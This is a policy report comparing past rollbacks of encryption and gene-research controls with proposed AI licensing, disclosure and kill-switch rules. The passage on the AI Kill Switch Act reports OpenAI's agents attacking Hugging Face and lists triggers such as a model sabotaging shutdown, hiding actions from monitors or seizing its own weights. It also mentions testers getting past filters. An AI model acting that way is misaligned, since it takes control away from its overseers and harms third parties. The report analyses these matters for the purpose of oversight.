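Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, which he had described in an academic paper, a program and a set of English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the text of a program as people write it, is speech, and later that year that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

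In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules for exporting encryption source code violated the First Amendment, applying the test from the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered little better than no limit. Agencies had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government could have argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, a recognised exception, but it did not.

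The majority called its holding narrow. It covered source code as cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and the judges expressed no opinion on object code, the translated version a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought exporting source code was more like shipping a tool than speaking, since most people want the code to hide their messages and have no interest in reading it.

The decision never took effect. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, two weeks after the White House announced looser rules. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. The case later ended without a final appeal ruling (SAN, 2026).

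#### From the State Department to the open market

SAN credits the first Bernstein ruling with pushing President Clinton to move commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. One clause of the order looks like a reply to the judge. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) wrote that officials must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it conveys.

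The rest of the order was stricter than the move suggests. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere, but Clinton waived that requirement for encryption, declaring that exports could harm national security even when comparable products were sold abroad. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports. The new policy let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, which meant that somebody else would hold a spare key that police could obtain.

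Businesses and privacy groups distrusted the spare keys, and in 1998 the administration dropped the promise as a condition for 56-bit exports. The main change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. A company could go ahead if officials had not objected within 30 days of a complete request. The 1938 drug law had also allowed products to go ahead if officials did not object in time. Anyone publishing free source code only had to email the bureau a copy or a web address by the time of publication.

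Companies still needed a licence to sell many encryption products to foreign governments, and seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits. The Commerce Department also kept its general power to license exports, which it used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

#### Which pressure did most

The courts, the spread of foreign software and the computer industry all put pressure on officials to relax encryption licensing, and the order of events suggests that the industry had the most influence. Officials relaxed the rules for banks in 1997, for insurers, hospitals and online shops in 1998, and for private buyers generally in 2000. Judges had no reason to prefer banks to hospitals, but software companies wanted to sell to all of these customers. By 1999 a House bill to end most encryption licences had 258 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber.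 It had not become law, and two committees had rewritten it to keep strict controls, but the administration could see how many members wanted looser rules.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the new rules as the outcome of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* gives more credit to a coalition of privacy groups, technical experts and companies. The two accounts are compatible, since the campaigners contributed arguments and lawsuits while the companies had most of the economic influence.

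Foreign supply made the encryption controls look pointless, but it can't fully explain why they were relaxed. The controls were already increasingly ineffective in the early 1990s, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, yet they lasted for most of the decade. Competition from Europe probably affected the final stage more. The United States loosened its rules again in October 2000 to match new ones in the European Union (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002).

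Bernstein and the other litigants had the most influence on the rules for published source code. The government stopped reviewing this code and asked only for notice, which removed the strongest constitutional objection before a higher court could rule on it.

### Gene research: a pause, then rules

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some biologists feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

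About 140 people, mainly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had to work in laboratories with one of four levels of security, often using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A local biosafety committee and NIH reviewed projects before they began. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment.

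#### What companies had to do

The guidelines bound researchers whose institutions took NIH money, and those who broke them could lose that funding. A company with no federal funds could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to private laboratories, but none passed. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and from 1980 they could submit projects to NIH voluntarily.

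The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months, then in February 1977 made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. Biogen and other biotechnology companies still set up there later.

The rules could still affect research in odd ways. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech succeeded first, using DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which was not subject to the strictest requirements.

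#### Testing the fear

NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. Nearly all the research used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. It soon disappeared from the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic by accident.

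NIH scientists then carried out a version of the experiment people had feared, in a maximum-security laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria rarely or never infected the animals, although tiny doses of the virus itself did. From 1979 NIH exempted many experiments and left most of the rest to local committees, and by the early 1980s few laboratory projects needed federal approval.

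This evidence was strongest for one weak strain, and many of the people who judged it wanted to do the research. But it addressed the danger directly, and the results could have shown that the research was dangerous.

#### The end of federal review of gene therapy

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee later also began reviewing gene therapy trials in public. The first approved American treatment began in 1990. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve trials but kept the public review, and the FDA could still stop a trial under drug law.

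In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that the committee had reviewed in 1995. The guidelines required researchers to report serious side effects promptly to NIH, but officials learned after his death that researchers using similar treatments had done so for only 39 of 691, and prior review had been of little use without reliable reporting.

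NIH (2016) narrowed the committee's in-depth reviews to selected trials, following advice from the Institute of Medicine. NIH (2019) ended these reviews and stopped requiring researchers to register gene-therapy trials and report their results to NIH. It argued that researchers were sending the same papers to two agencies, and that there was no longer enough evidence of special risk to treat gene therapy differently from other medical research.

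The 43 public comments were mixed. Some objected that gene editing had made the risks less predictable, and that neither the FDA nor hospital ethics boards offered the committee's open discussion. Others said that local biosafety committees lacked the expertise to manage alone. NIH replied that those committees had always been responsible for the job and could bring in outside experts. One critic said the small number of public reviews since 2016 was poor evidence that they were unnecessary, because it might reflect the fact that committee members could no longer choose trials for review.

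Young, writing for readers who run clinical research, reports that the change also closed a national database of gene-transfer studies. The change mainly removed public access to the evidence. The FDA still decides whether a trial can start, whoever pays for it, and local committees still review the biological hazards.

### Comparing the outcomes

| | Printing | Encryption | Gene research |
|---|---|---|---|
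| Who wanted relaxation | Members of Parliament, and readers and traders hurt by the guild's monopoly | Software companies and their customers, cryptographers, privacy groups | The scientists under review, later also research institutions and companies |
| Evidence they used | High prices, delays, arbitrary fees and searches | Broken 40-bit keys, foreign products, lost sales | Tests on bacteria and mice, later the record of gene-therapy trials |
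| What control remained | Prosecution after publication, newspaper tax, advance licences for plays | Technical review, licences for some government customers, banned destinations | Local biosafety review, FDA control of trials |
| Did the feared harm come? | Yes, if the fear was open criticism of ministers and the Church | Partly: criminals and hostile states use strong encryption | No known epidemic from recombinant bacteria; some deaths in gene-therapy trials |

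Gene research was the only field of the three in which officials relaxed a control mainly because they had tested the danger and found it smaller than they feared. In printing and encryption, the burdens of control had become too obvious to defend, and the people who bore them had enough votes or money to object. Nobody showed in 1695 that a free press was harmless to the government, or in 2000 that strong encryption was harmless to the NSA.

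The harm from encryption is the hardest to judge. Diffie and Landau observe in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that intelligence agencies expected its growth to deprive them of sources. Police have since complained often about messages they cannot read. But agencies rarely publish what they have missed, and they found other ways to get information, such as demanding data from the companies that hold it. The government did not restore the old export limits after the attacks of September 2001, its best political chance to do so. By then banks, shops and government offices relied on the same encryption that it had once tried to keep from foreigners.

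## Which rules are proposed to replace voluntary review, and how would they change behaviour?

A developer will delay a launch for a review only if ignoring the review would hurt it more than waiting. Under the voluntary American review, officials decide the consequences after a developer refuses, and these aren't published in advance. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that would put the penalties in writing, but some of the fines are small. Anthropic took in about $184m a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1m fine equals roughly eight minutes of its revenue.

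### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* still offers the most complete design for AI licensing. It adapts the way American regulators certify new types of aircraft, and it covers any developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of compute.

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow. The regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
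2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for a legal release and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator compares the results with the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of release and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

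The developer learns the requirements while it can still change the model cheaply, so it has a reason to build safeguards during training. It also gains nothing by launching before a rival if its own model has not passed. The design's first weak point is that a company could use an unapproved model internally without anyone noticing. Other problems described in the paper are the list of requirements, the reliability of the experiments, the crude compute threshold and the cost of the paperwork. Its urgent recommendations are for better tests, a first definition of "ready to release", and ways to detect large training runs, all of which a regulator would need before it could run the scheme well.

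*Certified Safe* supports the aviation model with the safety record of American commercial flying, which had only two deaths after 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in the 737 MAX crashes abroad.

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed something looser, "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. It could also stop training or use if a model's capabilities passed a threshold and the safeguards had not kept up. Evaluators would work inside each company. The outline does not yet specify which agency would decide or what the penalties for violations would be.

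The proposal's newest idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help to build its successor. A qualified agency could extend it. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day waiting period that exempts safety work. A company whose new model speeds up its research gains most by using it immediately, before anyone has examined it. The waiting period addresses that incentive, which a rule covering only public release does not.

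Making developers wait before they use a new model for their own AI research could also delay its release to customers. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, finishes its model Larch on 1 September and faces a 90-day wait. Its engineers cannot use Larch for research on new models until 30 November. If Northfield sells access before then, a rival can use Larch for that research, unless the law also binds customers. Northfield would therefore have a reason to hold Larch back from everyone until the wait ends.

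Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods would still let progress speed up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies could hide behind an approval. thezvi points out that leading developers already test their models before release, and asks what would happen if a model tested badly. He also thinks companies are giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

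Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will show whether he does.

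### Disclosure and audit in the states

State laws let developers decide whether to release a model but hold them accountable for what they publish. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter requirements apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation.

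*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design the precautions and gives officials ways to check their claims. The report finds that, after a year, California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that automates its own development. Much also depends on early decisions by officials, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed a framework must be. One contributor to the report now works at Anthropic and another at the California emergency office, which receives the incident reports.

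SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to publish a promise and ignore it, but also riskier to publish a demanding one. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A careful lawyer would probably recommend the same to any company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules. If other companies do this, the enforceable document will contain their least ambitious promises.

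New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Fines reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The state also has a testing programme.

Illinois adds outside audits, and California passed its own laws on AI auditors in 2026. An audit makes it harder to hide a weak safeguard, because someone outside the company sees the evidence. How much harder depends on who pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. An AI auditor that depends on three or four large clients would be similarly tempted to approve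 weak safeguards.

### A certificate in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy writer who briefly advised the Trump White House and now works at OpenAI, proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025. The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers, and could withdraw the licence of a body that did its job badly. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

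The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait a month shows how reducing liability could encourage caution. Waiting costs $100m, the possible harm is $50bn, and the developer expects courts to make it pay 10% of the damage. Suppose certification requires a month of tests, which would reduce the chance of harm from 4% to 3%.

| Choice | Cost of waiting | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
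| Release now | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Wait, without a certificate | $100m | $150m | $250m |
| Wait, with a certificate | $100m | $0 | $100m |

Without certification the developer releases at once, but with it the developer waits, because a month of tests gives it legal protection worth $150m. If the harm happens anyway, the victims lose the right to $5bn in damages (10% of $50bn).

Whether a developer seeks the certificate depends on how much liability it fears. At a 5% share, releasing at once costs $100m in expected damages, the same as the certificate. Below 5%, the developer has no reason to join. A voluntary certificate therefore appeals most to companies that expect courts to be tough on them. Once certified, a company also has little financial reason to do more than the standard requires. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei rejects the exchange altogether and wants companies to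 remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with every new rule.

The Frontier Act, a House bill, adopts the idea of licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, describes a single public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and competing organisations that decide how to test for it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. This gives verifiers a reason to be rigorous, but revocation may come too late, because a lax verifier may go unnoticed until a model causes harm. Fathom wants officials to have more power to make companies close gaps early, because the bill mostly reserves officials' powers for an imminent catastrophe.

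### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 2025 Carnegie paper that regulation should target companies rather than individual models. A developer would be covered if it spent, for example, $1bn a year on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute it used for any one model. The rules would apply to its whole business, including internal models, protection of research secrets and computer security.

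Basing duties on spending removes the incentive to choose a convenient label. Northfield would have the same duties whether it called its improved model Larch 1.1 or "experimental". Spending is also easier to audit than the number of operations in a training run. California already uses a version of this idea in SB 53, whose heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute.

A company-based rule has no natural point at which someone can refuse a release. Inspectors may find Northfield's security poor in March and improved in June, while Larch goes on sale in April. The rule also misses a small company that catches up cheaply, perhaps by training on a stronger model's answers. It therefore works better alongside a power to block dangerous releases than as a replacement for it.

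### What Congress has considered

Federal proposals range from tests that developers could not refuse to orders that would switch a model off.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the most direct replacement for voluntary testing in 2025. Their bill would make developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Energy Department before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would bring steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could propose a new threshold, but only Congress could adopt it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below the bill's 10²⁶ threshold.

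The AI Kill Switch Act followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100m in damage would also be a trigger. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first ask a company to disable one function.

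The bill covers systems that cost more than $100m in computing, have outside users, and earn at least $500m a year. An unreleased model has no customers and earns nothing, so the bill as described might not cover the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. It would also do little about downloaded weights. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2m a day, or $20m for defying an emergency order. The $20m fine is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue. If an order stopped most of a company's sales, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying, unless a court enforced the order.

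The broadest package began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of the leading developers every six months in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and the sponsors then split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee passed 11 bills in July but that none had reached the full House by mid-September. The safety provisions became the Frontier Act, which is before another committee. It would require risk plans, incident reports and outside verification, and would replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with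 federal rules.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger proposal, which would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophe. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should test the models.

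Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Theirs is the only one of these bills that would not let a company continue by improving its safeguards.

#### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to press for AI legislation and the White House to resist. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress begins will expire and must be reintroduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the Frontier Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, which left almost no room for delay.

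In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who could become its chair, published a framework for frontier AI. NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is closer to requiring approval before release than the Frontier Act is, though its effect depends on whether releasing a model that failed its audit would be illegal.

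President Trump can veto any of these proposals, and an override needs two-thirds of each house. A compromise probably depends on what happens to state laws. Companies want a single national rule enough to accept some federal duties, and Democrats will want those duties to be strict before they give up California's. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also called for federal law to override state laws only on the safety functions that the federal law covers.

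### Objections to approval, and replies

#### It would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would end in "pure regulatory capture", with the leading companies shaping rules that keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's partisan account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan.

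Thresholds partly address this concern, since every federal bill described here would exempt a company that spends a few million dollars on training. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold. A $10m review takes 2% of the annual revenue of a company earning $500m, while Anthropic earns $10m in about 80 minutes. Public subsidies for first-time applicants, or fees in proportion to revenue, would reduce the gap. Secret voluntary review also favours large companies, since officials brief them first. The concern about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss, as the October industry draft shows.

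#### It would violate free speech

Opponents of AI licensing could cite the withdrawn Bernstein ruling on encryption source code, and argue that a model's weights are code and its answers are speech.

The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because nobody reads weights to learn ideas. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the code did. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a permit system that does not regulate content does not need the strict procedures required of film censors, as long as officials follow clear standards that courts can review. A rule about hacking ability might meet that test, but a rule against "harmful" political answers, like part of China's filing test, almost certainly would not.

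Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. A ban on internal use should raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publishing weights, since a company that uses a model for its own research is not addressing anyone.

Disclosure laws also have a constitutional problem. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced companies to speak on contested subjects. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a challenge where it requires facts, such as a test result or an incident, than where it requires a company's opinion about catastrophic risk.

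#### Officials do not know enough

Westover and Sheffield's objection applies to every proposal that relies on testing. If nobody can prove a model safe, a regulator's certificate may create false confidence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there.

Tests can show that a safeguard fails, even though they cannot prove that a model is safe. British testers have got past filters within hours, which is enough to justify delaying a release. A regulator could therefore refuse models that fail the tests without describing the others as safe. Licensed verifiers and embedded evaluators would bring in expertise that the civil service cannot afford, but they would not help with dangers that no one has thought to test for.

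#### A president could abuse it

Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Thierer thinks a kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion.

The June directive against Anthropic shows that officials already have such a power, with fewer limits than most bills would set. A statute can name the grounds for an order, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Those protections matter most when an order lasts for months, because few lawsuits finish as quickly as the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted under three weeks, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, which lasted 13 days. An agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss would help, though recent Supreme Court decisions have made such independence harder to protect. A new law would also have to close off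 the older export powers, or a president could use them to avoid its limits.

#### It would delay useful models

Sacks says that drug and aircraft approvals take years and that China would win in the meantime. Developers announced or planned about 12 notable launches between April and November 2026, or 1.5 a month, which is far fewer than his comparison suggests. If each review took 30 days, officials would have one or two models under review at a time. If they had staff for only one, the backlog would grow by one model every two months. Approval speed would depend at least as much on the agency's budget as on the law.

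Congress could limit the wait by setting a deadline for reviews, as long as a missed deadline did not count as consent. It could instead refund fees for late reviews, or allow a limited preview while examiners finish. Amodei responds to concerns about China by arguing that America can protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. Those measures would allow time for a review lasting weeks, but would help much less with one lasting a year.

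### Which weakness each proposal would address

Most proposals deal with one or two of the four weaknesses of a gate (absent, voluntary, temporary or unenforced) and leave another in place.

| Proposal | Incentive it changes | Weakness it addresses | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* licensing | Removes the reward for launching an untested model before a rival | Absent, voluntary | Enforcement against secret internal use |
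| Amodei's five principles | Reduces the gain from using a new model at once to build the next | Absent, voluntary | No agency or penalties yet |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Make it riskier to break a published promise | Unenforced | Companies write the promises, and fines are small |
| Illinois audits | Make weak safeguards harder to hide | Unenforced | The developer still decides on release |
| Ball's private certification | Makes tests cheaper than the expected lawsuits | Absent | Voluntary, and unattractive where liability is low |
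| Company-based rules | Remove the benefit of relabelling a model | Absent for internal use and updates | No fixed point at which to refuse a release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Makes skipping government tests expensive | Voluntary | A rigid compute threshold |
| Frontier Act | Gives verifiers a licence to lose | Voluntary, unenforced | Officials can act only late |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Adds a daily fine for defying a shutdown order | Temporary | No check before release, and fines that a rich company could pay |
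| Senate negotiators' draft | Makes developers answer for careless design and lets officials block a release | Absent, voluntary | No published text, and no agreed tester |
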